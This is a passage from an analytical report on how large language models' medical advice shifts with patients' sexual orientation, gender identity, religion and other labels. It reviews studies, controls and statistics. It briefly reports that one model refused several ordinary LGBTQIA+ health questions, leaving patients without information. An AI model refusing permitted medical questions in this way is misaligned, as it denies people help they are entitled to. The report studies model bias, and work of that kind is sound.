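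The models were also more likely to say that psychological stress was affecting a patient's pain if the patient was Black and gay or lesbian (2.69 times the control's odds). Race probably explains part of this, since White patients had lower odds than the control (0.59 times).

The abstract says that models often recommended opioids more for unhoused, Black and LGBTQIA+ patients, even though they labelled these patients as high risk. The high-risk label fits the results for unhoused patients, whose average risk score was 1.45 points above the control's 2.84. For Black gay or lesbian patients, the difference was only 0.042 points, which is too small to matter to a doctor.

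Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* describes another group's tests of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which found no differences in opioid recommendations between patients of different races or sexes. These results make the race results in the pain study less certain, but they don't address sexual orientation.

The main differences in the study of bowel and stomach symptoms were again in mental health referrals. Levartovsky and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.50 for Black transgender women, 1.44 for Black transgender men, 1.63 for Black unhoused patients and 1.49 for low-income patients. They attribute the pattern to transgender identity and low socioeconomic status. Their written results don't name gay, lesbian or bisexual patients among the affected groups.

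For dizziness, the effect was the opposite. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), models recommended mental health referrals less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points), Black homeless patients (9.1 points) and homeless patients in general (7.7 points) than for unlabelled patients. The differences were smaller when the vignette contained clearer diagnostic information. The abstract gives no result for sexual orientation.

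This reversal is hard to explain if models simply associate marginalised groups with mental illness and therefore refer them more. Models may already associate unexplained dizziness with anxiety in any patient. Referrals would then start from a high rate, and a label might make the models more likely to suggest other causes. The dizziness study also used a different set of models and asked each question ten times, so the symptom may not be the only reason for the difference.

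Patients' sexual orientation had no meaningful effect on whether models judged them eligible for clinical trials. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* had models rate from 1 to 5 whether patients met the entry criteria of real trials. The researchers treated differences below 0.10 as trivial, and only homelessness had a larger effect, lowering the rating by 0.12.

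The trial results suggest that a label affects a model's answers less when the criteria are explicit. A trial protocol lists the conditions a patient must meet to enter. In the emergency study, the model had to judge whether a mental health assessment was "indicated" without being given any criteria. This could explain why that question produced the largest differences, and why more diagnostic information reduced the differences for dizziness.

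### How much of this is independent evidence?

One group of researchers produced most of these results. Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang co-wrote the emergency, pain, bowel and dizziness studies and also worked on *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels. The trial-screening study also uses one control and 33 labels, and the OpenEvidence study uses the group's emergency questions.

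The large number of answers in these studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because repeating a question doesn't fix an oddly worded label or vague wording. Language models also wrote the vignettes for the pain and bowel studies, as they did for the first emergency study. The strongest confirmation would come from researchers who wrote their own cases, labels and questions.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior* (2026), a smaller study, compared the text of models' answers to mental health questions that stated no identity, a straight identity or an LGBTQIA+ identity. In nine of the answers to people who had disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity, the model discussed that identity more than the question required. The answers to the other two versions of those questions didn't mention identity. When one person who had stated no identity asked about hearing voices and about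 medication, the model assumed a sexual identity and wrote about that instead.

These answers show how a label can draw attention away from a person's actual problem. But they all concern mental health, so they can't confirm that models recommend unnecessary assessments for gay patients with physical complaints.

### What wrong referrals cost patients

The emergency study asked only whether a "mental health assessment" was indicated, which could mean a few screening questions or a long interview with a psychiatrist. For a patient with a sprained back, unnecessary screening questions might be a minor inconvenience, but an unnecessary psychiatric interview could be a serious mistake.

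In the invented example from earlier, 100 of 1,000 gay patients need an assessment. The model refers 500 of the 1,000 without the label and 660 with it. The results below assume that the label makes the model refer more patients without making it any better at choosing them.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, and needs an assessment | 50 | 66 |
| Referred, but doesn't need one | 450 | 594 |
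| Needs one, but isn't referred | 50 | 34 |

The additional 160 referrals reach 16 more people who need help and lead to 144 unnecessary assessments. That might be worthwhile if the assessment takes two minutes and the patients who would otherwise be missed are at risk of suicide, but it would not be if each assessment takes hours and there are few psychiatrists.

Over-referral is most dangerous when it leads a doctor to label a physical condition as psychological, which Omar and colleagues warn could happen. In one of their published examples, a 70-year-old has severe chest pain that spreads to the back, which can be a sign of a tear in the body's main artery. At least five models recommended a mental health assessment when this patient was described as gay or lesbian. Since the labels for sexual orientation hardly changed the answers about tests and admission, the models seem to have added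 the assessment to the usual medical care. But a doctor who reads the recommendation may still suspect anxiety and lose time.

Unnecessary referrals could also make patients less open with doctors. Chang and colleagues cite figures in which 16% of LGBTQIA+ people report discrimination in healthcare and 18% avoid care because they fear mistreatment. If a man seeking help for back pain mentions his husband and is then asked about his mental health, he may not mention his husband at a later visit, when the information might matter to his care.

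Under-referral does a different kind of harm, because a patient with depression or severe anxiety may go home without help. Some of these conditions are more common among gay, lesbian and bisexual people, so never recommending an assessment for them would also be a mistake. In the dizziness study, a Black transgender woman was less likely to get a referral than an unlabelled patient with the same symptoms. If her dizziness came from panic attacks, she might have more tests and still not learn the cause.

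A bias score that ignores direction treats unnecessary referrals and missed referrals as equal errors. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which tests models on emergency cases involving children, counts cases rated too urgent separately from cases rated not urgent enough. If clinicians first decided which patients need a mental health assessment, researchers could report how many gay patients a model refers unnecessarily and how many it misses, alongside the same two numbers for patients whose sexual orientation is not stated.

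## When should sexual orientation or religion change medical care?

A patient's sexual orientation or religion should change their care when it gives the doctor information that affects the decision and isn't already in the notes. The relevant fact is usually more specific than the identity, such as whom the patient has had sex with, which treatments they refuse, or where their ancestors came from. Identity is only a rough guide to these facts, and doctors can often ask about them directly.

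A model's changed answer is therefore a mistake only if the patient's identity shouldn't have changed it, or shouldn't have changed it so much.

### Tests for sexually transmitted infections

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes guidelines for doctors on sexually transmitted infections. *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* was still the current edition in 2026. The table summarises CDC's advice on testing men without symptoms, from *Screening Recommendations and Considerations Referenced in Treatment Guidelines and Original Sources*.

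| Infection | Men who have sex with women | Men who have sex with men |
|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia | Too little evidence to recommend testing low-risk men | At least yearly, at the urethra and rectum |
| Gonorrhoea | Too little evidence to recommend testing low-risk men | At least yearly, at the urethra, rectum and throat |
| Syphilis | Men at increased risk | At least yearly |
| HIV | All men aged 13 to 64 | At least yearly if the man or his partner has had another partner since the last test |
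| Hepatitis B | Men at increased risk | All men |
| Hepatitis C | Nearly all adults | Nearly all adults |

Both the groups in the table and the details of the advice depend on behaviour. CDC's *Men Who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* explains that the term often refers to sexual behaviour alone, so it can include a man who identifies as heterosexual. A man needs a rectal test if he has had receptive anal sex in the past year and a throat test if he has had receptive oral sex. If he or his partners have several partners, he may need tests every three to six months.

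Doctors need to know whether a male patient has sex with men because most gonorrhoea and chlamydia infections of the throat and rectum cause no symptoms. The CDC estimates that testing only the urine or urethra might miss about 70% of gonorrhoea and chlamydia infections among men who have sex with men. A model that assumed every male patient has sex only with women would leave out the throat and rectal tests most likely to find these infections.

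The word "gay" in a note can prompt a doctor to consider certain tests, but it doesn't settle which ones a man needs. The CDC warns that doctors and patients may be too uncomfortable to discuss sex in detail, and that tests sometimes find infections at sites where a patient reported no exposure. It therefore allows doctors to offer rectal and throat tests to men who have sex with men even if they report no exposure there.

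### Who should get preventive doxycycline?

The antibiotic doxycycline can prevent some of these infections if taken within 72 hours after sex. *CDC Clinical Guidelines on the Use of Doxycycline Postexposure Prophylaxis* (Bachmann, Barbee et al., 2024) recommends that doctors offer it to men who have sex with men and to transgender women if they have had syphilis, chlamydia or gonorrhoea in the past 12 months. In three large trials, doxycycline reduced syphilis and chlamydia by more than 70% and gonorrhoea by about half.

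The CDC's recommendation on taking doxycycline after sex to prevent bacterial infections covers gay and bisexual men and transgender women partly because researchers studied these groups. The only trial in cisgender women, with 449 participants in Kenya, found no significant benefit. But only 29% of hair samples from women assigned to take doxycycline contained it, so the drug may work for women who use it. The CDC leaves decisions about other patients to the doctor's judgement.

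Other authorities make similar recommendations. *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society guideline on doxycycline post-exposure prophylaxis* (Gill, Kassim and colleagues, 2026) compares guidance from the US, the UK, Europe and the World Health Organization, all of which mainly supports the drug for men who have sex with men and transgender women. The UK guideline further limits this to people at elevated risk of syphilis.

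Within these groups, a recent infection is a much better guide than identity to who needs doxycycline. Bachmann and colleagues cite a study of 2,981 men who have sex with men, in which a quarter of the men had 76% of the bacterial infections. If doctors offered doxycycline to every gay man, many would get an antibiotic they don't need, which can encourage resistant bacteria. The CDC team also acknowledges that its wording conflates gender identity, sexual orientation and sexual behaviour.

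### Blood, fasting and drugs made from animals

Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood is a standard example of a religious belief that changes treatment. On 18 September 2026, the religion's Governing Body announced that each member may now decide whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* adds that the refusal of whole blood has not changed.

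Hospitals usually transfuse these components separately, so the exception covers most transfusions. Two Jehovah's Witnesses with the same injury may now want opposite treatments, so doctors need to know each patient's own decision. A model trained before the announcement may still give advice as if both would refuse red cells, which could lead to the death of a patient who would have accepted them. Advice that presumes both would accept could lead a doctor to violate a patient's wishes. If the patient is unconscious, doctors may have to rely on written instructions, and instructions signed before September 2026 may be out of date.

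Fasting can also change treatment. During Ramadan, many Muslims take no food, drink or tablets between dawn and sunset. Someone who takes insulin or certain other diabetes drugs without eating can develop dangerously low blood sugar, so a doctor may need to change the dose or its timing. But many Muslims don't fast when they are ill, and people of other religions fast too, so a doctor should ask whether the patient plans to fast and for how long.

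Some medicines come from animals. Heparin, which prevents blood clots, usually comes from pig intestines, and many capsules contain gelatin from pigs or cattle. A Muslim, Jewish or Hindu patient may object to some of these products, and so may an atheist who is vegan. Others accept them when there is no good alternative. If a patient says they are Muslim, the doctor has a reason to mention the source of a drug, but not to withhold heparin if the patient needs it urgently.

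Religion can also suggest a patient's ancestry. Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder, is more common among people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, so couples with that ancestry may want a test when planning a pregnancy. Converting to Judaism doesn't raise a person's risk, and an atheist with four Ashkenazi grandparents still has the higher risk.

None of these religious reasons applies to most exam questions. For example, knowing that a patient is Catholic does not help determine how her heart muscle has changed.

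### How much should a label change a diagnosis?

Even when a label is relevant, it may be much weaker evidence than the patient's symptoms and test results. Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. It works most simply with odds, which compare the probabilities of two possible diagnoses:

new odds = old odds × strength of the new evidence

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely it makes one diagnosis relative to the other. Consider an invented version of the case in which GPT-5.1 switched from hepatorenal syndrome to HIV-associated nephropathy. A man has cirrhosis and kidney failure, and his notes don't mention his sexual orientation. Suppose his history and test results favour hepatorenal syndrome by 200 to 1. The doctor then learns that he is gay, which we'll assume makes HIV, and therefore HIV-associated nephropathy, 20 times likelier relative to hepatorenal syndrome:

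new odds in favour of hepatorenal syndrome = 200 × 1/20 = 10

Hepatorenal syndrome is still ten times as likely as HIV-associated nephropathy, so it should remain the leading diagnosis. If these are the only two possibilities, the chance of HIV-associated nephropathy rises from 0.5% to about 9%, which could justify an HIV test if the man hasn't had one recently.

The result depends on how strong the other evidence is.

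| Odds of hepatorenal syndrome without the label | Odds with the label | More likely diagnosis with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1 | 10 to 1 | Hepatorenal syndrome |
| 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Neither |
| 5 to 1 | 1 to 4 | HIV-associated nephropathy |

In the last row, a model would be right to change its answer. To judge whether a change is justified, researchers therefore need to know how strongly the rest of the vignette supports the original answer. Exam questions usually give enough detail to make one answer clearly best, so the patient's sexual orientation or religion, if given realistic weight, should rarely change it.

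The factor of 20 is invented, but it is about the right size for men in the US. The CDC estimates a lifetime HIV risk of one in six for men who have sex with men and one in 524 for heterosexual men. If 4% of men have sex with men, the average risk for all men is about one in 118, so learning that a man has sex with men raises his estimated risk by a factor of about 20. This is only a rough check, because lifetime risk differs from the chance that a patient has HIV now, and "gay" describes identity rather than behaviour.

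By the same arithmetic, the label "heterosexual" is also informative, because a heterosexual man should be less than a quarter as likely to have HIV as a man whose orientation is unknown. In the invented case, the odds in favour of hepatorenal syndrome would rise from 200 to 1 to nearly 900 to 1, but the answer would stay the same.

More specific facts can outweigh the label. Suppose the gay patient had a recent negative HIV test that makes HIV 100 times less likely. The odds of hepatorenal syndrome would then rise from 10:1 to 1,000:1, which is higher than they were before the doctor learned his orientation.

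### What differences in mental health can justify

Gay, lesbian and bisexual people have higher rates of some mental health problems, so a model that recommends more mental health assessments for them isn't necessarily relying on a false stereotype.

*The Link Between Opioid Misuse and Suicidal Ideation* (Schafer, Schott and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 45,000 adults in a 2021 US survey. Among heterosexual respondents, 5.0% said they had seriously thought about killing themselves in the past 12 months, compared with 14.1% of gay and lesbian respondents and 24.0% of bisexual respondents. The paper also cites earlier work that found a greater risk of depression and anxiety among bisexual people than among gay men and lesbians.

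Orientation doesn't explain all of this difference. In the study, 56% of bisexual respondents were aged 18 to 25, compared with 27% of heterosexual respondents, and age was strongly related to suicidal thoughts. A medical vignette normally states the patient's age, so a model should already account for it. The researchers also didn't weight the answers to match the US population. The raw percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular patient, such as a 60-year-old bisexual man with a cough.

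Schafer and colleagues recommend that doctors routinely screen sexual minority patients for suicidal thoughts and opioid misuse. But screening only these patients would miss most people who need help. Heterosexual people made up 64% of the respondents who reported suicidal thoughts, because they far outnumbered sexual minority respondents.

In 2023, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises doctors, recommended screening all adults for depression and adults under 65 for anxiety. If a clinic follows this advice, a patient's sexual orientation shouldn't affect whether they are screened, and any follow-up should depend mostly on their answers.

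The table shows why, using the survey's rates and an invented questionnaire. A positive result multiplies someone's odds of having had suicidal thoughts by 6, and a negative result divides those odds by 5.

| | Heterosexual | Gay or lesbian | Bisexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before the questionnaire | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Chance after a positive result | 24% | 50% | 65% |
| Chance after a negative result | 1% | 3% | 6% |

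A heterosexual patient with a positive questionnaire result is much more likely to have had suicidal thoughts than a gay or bisexual patient with a negative one. Orientation still changes the estimate, but a doctor would make better decisions from the questionnaire result alone than from orientation alone.

These rates could justify some difference in referrals. If a model referred exactly the people who had had suicidal thoughts, its referral rate would be 9 percentage points higher for gay and lesbian patients than for heterosexual patients, and 19 points higher for bisexual patients. Age and other details in the notes would account for part of these gaps.

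A model can't identify exactly those people, so it needs a threshold of risk above which an assessment is worthwhile. For two minutes of questions, a 2% chance of finding a serious problem might be enough, and every group in the survey exceeds that. For a long psychiatric interview, a doctor might want at least a 30% chance, and no group reaches that on orientation alone. At a threshold of 10%, the survey's rates would justify assessing every gay, lesbian and bisexual patient, but not heterosexual patients who have no other warning signs. A modest difference in risk can therefore produce a very large difference in referrals, but only for a narrow range of thresholds.

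This makes the emergency-department results harder to judge from rates alone. Omar and colleagues reported a 32% increase in recommendations, which is smaller in relative terms than the nearly threefold difference in suicidal thoughts between gay and heterosexual respondents. The physicians' review of individual cases is therefore better evidence of a mistake than the increase is.

### Psychiatry questions on the medical exam

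The two orientation labels lowered accuracy about equally on the 423 psychiatry and substance use questions that Testoni and Calixto analysed separately. If models exaggerate the link between being gay and mental illness, one might expect the label "homosexual" to lower accuracy more than the other on these questions.

| Model | Correct answers with no label | Fewer correct with "heterosexual" | Fewer correct with "homosexual" |
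|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 272 | 9 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 261 | 7 | 6 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 300 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 343 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1,176 | 29 | 31 |

The paper gives these results as percentages. They match whole numbers of questions only if the changes for the three Llama-based models are relative to each model's starting score, so the table treats them that way. If all the changes were percentage points, the average loss would be about 2.6 points with either label, and the comparison between the labels would still hold.

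In the main experiment, the same four models lost about 1.1 percentage points more with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual". On 423 questions, a difference of that size would be about five questions per model, which random variation could easily hide.

Multiple-choice questions may also hide a stereotype. Suppose a model treats every mental illness as twice as common among gay people. When the options are four mental illnesses, the label doubles the odds of all four and leaves their order unchanged. But the same stereotype could make the model recommend a mental health assessment for a gay patient with back pain, because that decision depends on how likely the patient is to have any mental illness. A model could therefore score about the same with and without the label on these questions and still recommend many unnecessary referrals.

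The researchers also selected questions using keywords for neurocognitive conditions such as dementia, so the sample isn't limited to disorders with known differences by sexual orientation.

### A test that includes relevant identities

Most experiments use labels that shouldn't affect the answer. Chang and colleagues also included cases in which identity should change care. They consulted specialists at Stanford and sorted their prompts by whether the patient's identity should affect care and whether medicine has a known history of bias on the topic. The table covers the 21 prompts about LGBTQIA+ patients or their care. The other 17 are matching versions without an LGBTQIA+ term.

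| Should identity affect care? | Known history of bias? | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 4 | Whether lesbian women need cervical screening |
| Possibly | Yes | 2 | How to treat hair loss in a transgender woman |
| Yes | Yes | 11 | What to offer a bisexual man after sex without a condom |
| No | No | 4 | What could cause a gay man's runny nose and cough |

Ten of the 21 prompts concern sexual orientation, including asexuality, ten concern gender identity or transition, and one concerns a patient with an intersex condition. Some prompts are one-line questions, and others use realistic clinical notes.

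The researchers gave each prompt once to May 2024 versions of four models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Secure GPT, a private system at Stanford Medicine built on GPT-4. All four are now old. Three medical students reviewed the answers, using criteria they had developed with clinicians who specialise in LGBTQIA+ health. Two students checked each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

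Across the four models, the reviewers judged 43 to 62% of answers inappropriate on the 21 prompts with an LGBTQIA+ term, and 47 to 65% on the 17 prompts without one. These results show no sign that the term made answers worse overall, but the test could easily have missed a difference. With so few prompts, one answer changes a model's score by about five or six percentage points. The two sets also differ in difficulty, since four of the LGBTQIA+ prompts have no matching version without the term and many require specialist knowledge.

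The high failure rates partly reflect strict marking. Claude 3 Haiku correctly answered that lesbian women need cervical screening, but the reviewers marked the answer inaccurate because it left out some screening options and said that the American Cancer Society, among others, recommends starting at 21, when the society recommends 25. These errors are less serious than telling a lesbian patient that she doesn't need screening.

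The reviewers didn't know which model had written an answer, but they could see the identity term and compared the two versions of a prompt to look for bias. This helped them notice subtle differences, though their expectations could also have influenced their judgements. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

### Stereotypes and omissions

Overall failure rates were similar whether or not the prompt included an LGBTQIA+ term, but the kinds of mistakes differed. Inaccurate answers tended to misstate clinical guidelines when the prompt had no such term, while answers to prompts with one were more often illogical or left out care that the patient's identity made relevant.

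Some answers gave identity too much weight. For a man with a runny nose and cough whose notes mentioned several male partners, Claude 3 Haiku gave his sexual history as one reason to consider COVID-19. It also suggested sexually transmitted infections that didn't fit his symptoms. Another answer, to a gay man with the same symptoms, included a request to "be honest" about them. The request didn't appear when the prompt left out the word "gay". Models also treated low sexual desire in asexual patients as a medical problem, although it may not bother the patient.

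Other answers gave identity too little weight. When a man sought care after sex without a condom, models answered as if he had only female partners and gave incomplete prevention advice. For a transgender man considering testosterone, Gemini 1.5 Flash recommended freezing sperm, which he doesn't produce. Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer three of the 21 LGBTQIA+ prompts and none of the other prompts. Refusing avoids a biased answer but leaves the patient without information.

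Chang and colleagues' main example of an omission is that no model suggested preventive doxycycline for a bisexual man who came in 24 hours after sex without a condom. Two facts weaken this criticism. The CDC published its final recommendation on 6 June 2024, after the date of the models tested, although a draft had been public since October 2023. The one-line version of the question also doesn't mention a recent infection, which the main recommendation requires. A good answer would have asked about recent infections and male partners, then discussed doxycycline if it might help.

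A model that ignored identity completely would avoid the stereotypes but repeat the omissions. It would get a perfect score in any experiment that counts every changed answer as bias. But it would give a bisexual man the same advice as a man who has sex only with women, and it would plan the same transfusion for a patient who refuses blood as for one who accepts it. When a patient's notes were incomplete, it would also have to fill the gaps, and it could easily assume what is true of most patients, such as that a man has only female partners.

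How a model should respond depends on why the patient has come. If a gay man has a runny nose and a cough, the model should suggest a cold or another common infection, as it would for anyone else. If he comes for a sexual health check, it should ask what kinds of sex he has had, because a urine test alone could miss an infection in his throat or rectum.

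## Are models reacting to the group, or to any added detail?

Models seem to react to both. When exam questions describe the patient as gay, models answer less accurately, and a little over half of that drop appears to be a reaction to the group. The rest also occurs when the questions describe the patient as heterosexual. The extra mental health referrals seem to depend more on the group, but neither of the two main experiments includes all the controls needed to be sure.

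### Three explanations and their controls

Suppose a model diagnoses a kidney stone in the unlabelled control, but appendicitis when the case says the patient is gay. The model may be reacting to the patient being gay, or it may be distracted by any extra sentence. It may also switch between the two diagnoses at random, even when the case stays the same.

| Explanation | Control it needs |
|---|---|
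| Random variation between runs | The same unaltered case, run again |
| Distraction by any extra sentence | An irrelevant sentence, such as "The patient is left-handed" |
| A reaction to the particular group | A majority label, such as "The patient identifies as heterosexual" |

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions. Its score on the unaltered questions varies between 796 and 804 over several reruns, which is the noise floor. It gets 790 right when an added sentence calls the patient "left-handed", 788 with "heterosexual" and 770 with "homosexual". Adding a sentence on any topic therefore lowers the score by about 10, and mentioning sexual orientation has almost no further effect. Calling the patient homosexual instead of heterosexual lowers the score by another 18.

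Even a neutral sentence can be medically relevant to some questions. For example, neurologists record which hand a patient uses because it helps predict which side of the brain controls language, so researchers who mention handedness would have to leave out questions where that matters. They should also use several neutral sentences, since any single one could affect the answers in an odd way.

### Splitting the loss on exam questions

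In Testoni and Calixto's experiment, the label "homosexual" lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points across the nine models, and "heterosexual" lowered it by 1.2. If adding any sentence about orientation lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, the remaining 1.5 points, or about 35 of the 2,364 questions, are a reaction to the group. OpenBioLLM-70B raises that 1.5-point average a lot, because its gap between the two labels was 4.6 points, while the other eight models averaged 1.1.

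The three religious labels give a second estimate of how much an extra sentence lowers scores, between 0.6 and 1.3 points on average. With any of them as the baseline, "homosexual" would lower scores by a further 1.4 to 2.1 points.

The split changes with where the label appears and how the question is formatted. The table gives average losses in percentage points, and each pair of rows compares the same models.

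| Test | Loss with "heterosexual" | Loss with "homosexual" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, separate sentence | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Same four models, opening phrase | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Three models, multiple choice | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Same three models, no answer options | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

Moving the label into the opening phrase removed most of the loss from "heterosexual". The pattern is clearer without OpenBioLLM-70B. In the other three models, the loss from "heterosexual" fell from 1.6 points to 0.2, while the gap between the labels hardly changed, from 1.6 to 1.4. This suggests that much of the distraction comes from an out-of-place sentence, and that the reaction to the group is a separate effect. Three models are too few to be confident, but the result is hard to explain by odd text alone.

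Questions without answer options are closer to ordinary use. On these, more than three quarters of the loss was specific to the word "homosexual", so distraction explains less of the loss than it does on questions with answer options.

Subtracting one label's effect from the other's is still crude. "Heterosexual" brings up sex, which may lead a model to consider sexually transmitted infections in a patient with a cough. The subtraction counts that as distraction, although a detail like "left-handed" wouldn't cause it. "Heterosexual" also implies a lower risk of HIV, so it could steer a model away from some wrong answers. The gap would then include help from "heterosexual" as well as harm from the other label.

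Because doctors rarely write "heterosexual" in a note, the word may also disrupt a model's answers more than "homosexual" does. If so, the 1.2 points would overstate how much an extra sentence ordinarily hurts performance.

### Could random variation explain the gap?

Random variation could explain the gap between the two labels in most individual models, but probably not the average gap across all nine. Testoni and Calixto mark the difference in accuracy as significant in only two models, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

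They report neither a rerun of the unlabelled questions nor a neutral sentence, but their confidence figures allow a rough estimate of the noise floor. If *n* answers switch between right and wrong on a rerun, chance will change the score by more than this many questions about 5% of the time:

1.96 × √*n*

Subtracting a model's average confidence from 1 gives an approximate ceiling on *n*. For example, if a model gets a question right in nine of ten runs, nine of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain one right and one wrong answer, so the chance of a switch is 20%. The confidence score for those votes is 0.77, and 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. For most patterns of votes, the chance of a switch is close to 1 − confidence or below it, partly because some runs disagree only about which wrong answer to give.

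GPT-5.1's average confidence on the unlabelled questions was 92.7%, so a rerun should change at most about 7.3% of its 2,364 answers, or 173. Chance would then rarely change its score by more than 26 questions (1.96 × √173), or 1.1 percentage points. The table gives this estimate for each model.

| Model | Most answers likely to switch on a rerun | Noise floor, points | Gap between the two labels, points |
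|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 173 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 201 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 334 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 396 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 593 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 601 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 604 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 833 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 946 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Only OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-4.1-mini have a gap above the noise floor, and they are the two models with a significant difference in the study. Qwen3-4B has a larger gap than GPT-4.1-mini, but it is much less consistent from run to run, so a gap of that size is weaker evidence of a real effect.

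Averaging over nine models cancels much of the noise. By the same estimate, chance would rarely move the average by more than about 0.6 points. The average gap is 1.5 points, or 1.1 without OpenBioLLM-70B, and the average loss from "heterosexual" is 1.2 points, so noise is unlikely to explain either.

The gap also went in the same direction in all nine models, which is further evidence. If each direction were equally likely and the models were independent, all nine gaps would go the same way only once in 256 experiments. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because five of the nine models are versions of Llama and may share a quirk in how they handle one of the two words.

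With nine tests, two or more would be significant by chance about 7% of the time, so the two significant gaps in accuracy are weak evidence on their own. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. By the rough figures above, OpenBioLLM-70B would still pass easily and GPT-4.1-mini would be borderline. The Brier scores are more convincing because six models have significant gaps.

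### The same split for mental health referrals

For mental health referrals, the published examples and the overall results support different answers. In the five example cases from Omar and colleagues, "heterosexual" triggered an assessment in four, almost as many as "gay/lesbian".

These five examples don't fit the idea that any added detail causes a referral. Only nine of the experiment's 23 labels appear in them. Six concern sexual orientation or gender identity, and the others are "Black", "unemployed" and "unhoused". Labels such as "Asian" and "high-income" also add a detail, but neither appears. In these examples, the models seem to have reacted to the subject of sexuality or gender, sometimes regardless of which group the label named.

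The overall results suggest a stronger reaction to the particular group. Across all 500 vignettes, "gay/lesbian" and "bisexual" significantly raised the rate of recommended assessments, but "heterosexual" did not. The study's 32% figure also compares LGBTQIA+ patients with both heterosexual patients and the control, which would make little sense unless those two had similar rates. The preprint's main text doesn't give the heterosexual rate, so an exact split like the one for exam accuracy isn't possible.

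How the researchers chose the five examples may explain the conflict. They looked for cases where at least five of the nine models changed their answer from "not indicated" for the control to "indicated" for a labelled patient, and each model had answered only once. Suppose each of the nine models recommends an assessment at random 20% of the time, whatever the label. Each model would then change from "not indicated" to "indicated" in 16% of comparisons, and at least five of the nine would do so for about 0.75% of the labelled copies, or 86 of 11,500. All the labels for a case share the same control answers, so an unusual set of control answers could make several labels look influential at once. Chance doesn't explain why the same few labels keep recurring, but it could have added "heterosexual" to some of the lists.

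Variation between runs matters less for the overall referral rates, because the models answered the mental health question 4,500 times for each label. If two labels both had a true rate of 30%, chance would rarely separate their measured rates by more than about 1.9 percentage points. The largest increase in the study was far bigger, at 32.2 points, but the smallest significant one was only 2.5 points.

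Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove several of the preprint's other findings. Its regressions make 92 comparisons, testing 23 labels against the control on four questions. About five would be significant by chance, and 20 were. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.0005. The mental health results, reported as below 0.001, could pass. The claim that models recommend more urgent care for transgender patients rests on increases in urgency (p = 0.02) and hospital admission (p = 0.043), which would not pass. The later journal version did correct for multiple comparisons.

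### Typing errors, tone and an interest in cardiology

Small changes unrelated to a patient's identity can also alter medical advice. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. The researchers changed the patients' messages in nine ways, then recorded whether four models recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician or receiving a clinical resource.

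Their experiment includes the rerun control that the two main studies lack. They sampled each answer three times and measured how often the advice changed when the message stayed the same. The first three columns of figures below show how many percentage points more often the advice changed when they altered the message. The last column shows the loss of diagnostic accuracy in a separate test on 1,333 written cases.

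| Change to the text | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Clinical resource | Loss of diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | not tested |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | not tested |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
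| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Nearly all of these changes remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Typing errors changed the advice about managing at home almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did. If the researchers had tested only gender, they could easily have mistaken a general sensitivity to small changes for gender bias.

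Some of the changes also pushed advice in one direction. Putting the whole message in lower case made models switch to recommending care at home 5.2 points more often than a rerun did. Swapping the patient's gender produced the same increase. A consistent shift in one direction is therefore not enough to show that a model is reacting to a group.

The two changes in tone are less neutral than the changes in formatting. Earlier research links uncertain and colourful language with women, so tone may suggest a gender to the model. Gourabathina and colleagues also used a language model to change the tone and gender in the messages, and the colourful versions were about 17 words longer than the originals. They added the typing errors and spaces with simple code, which makes those results easier to interpret.

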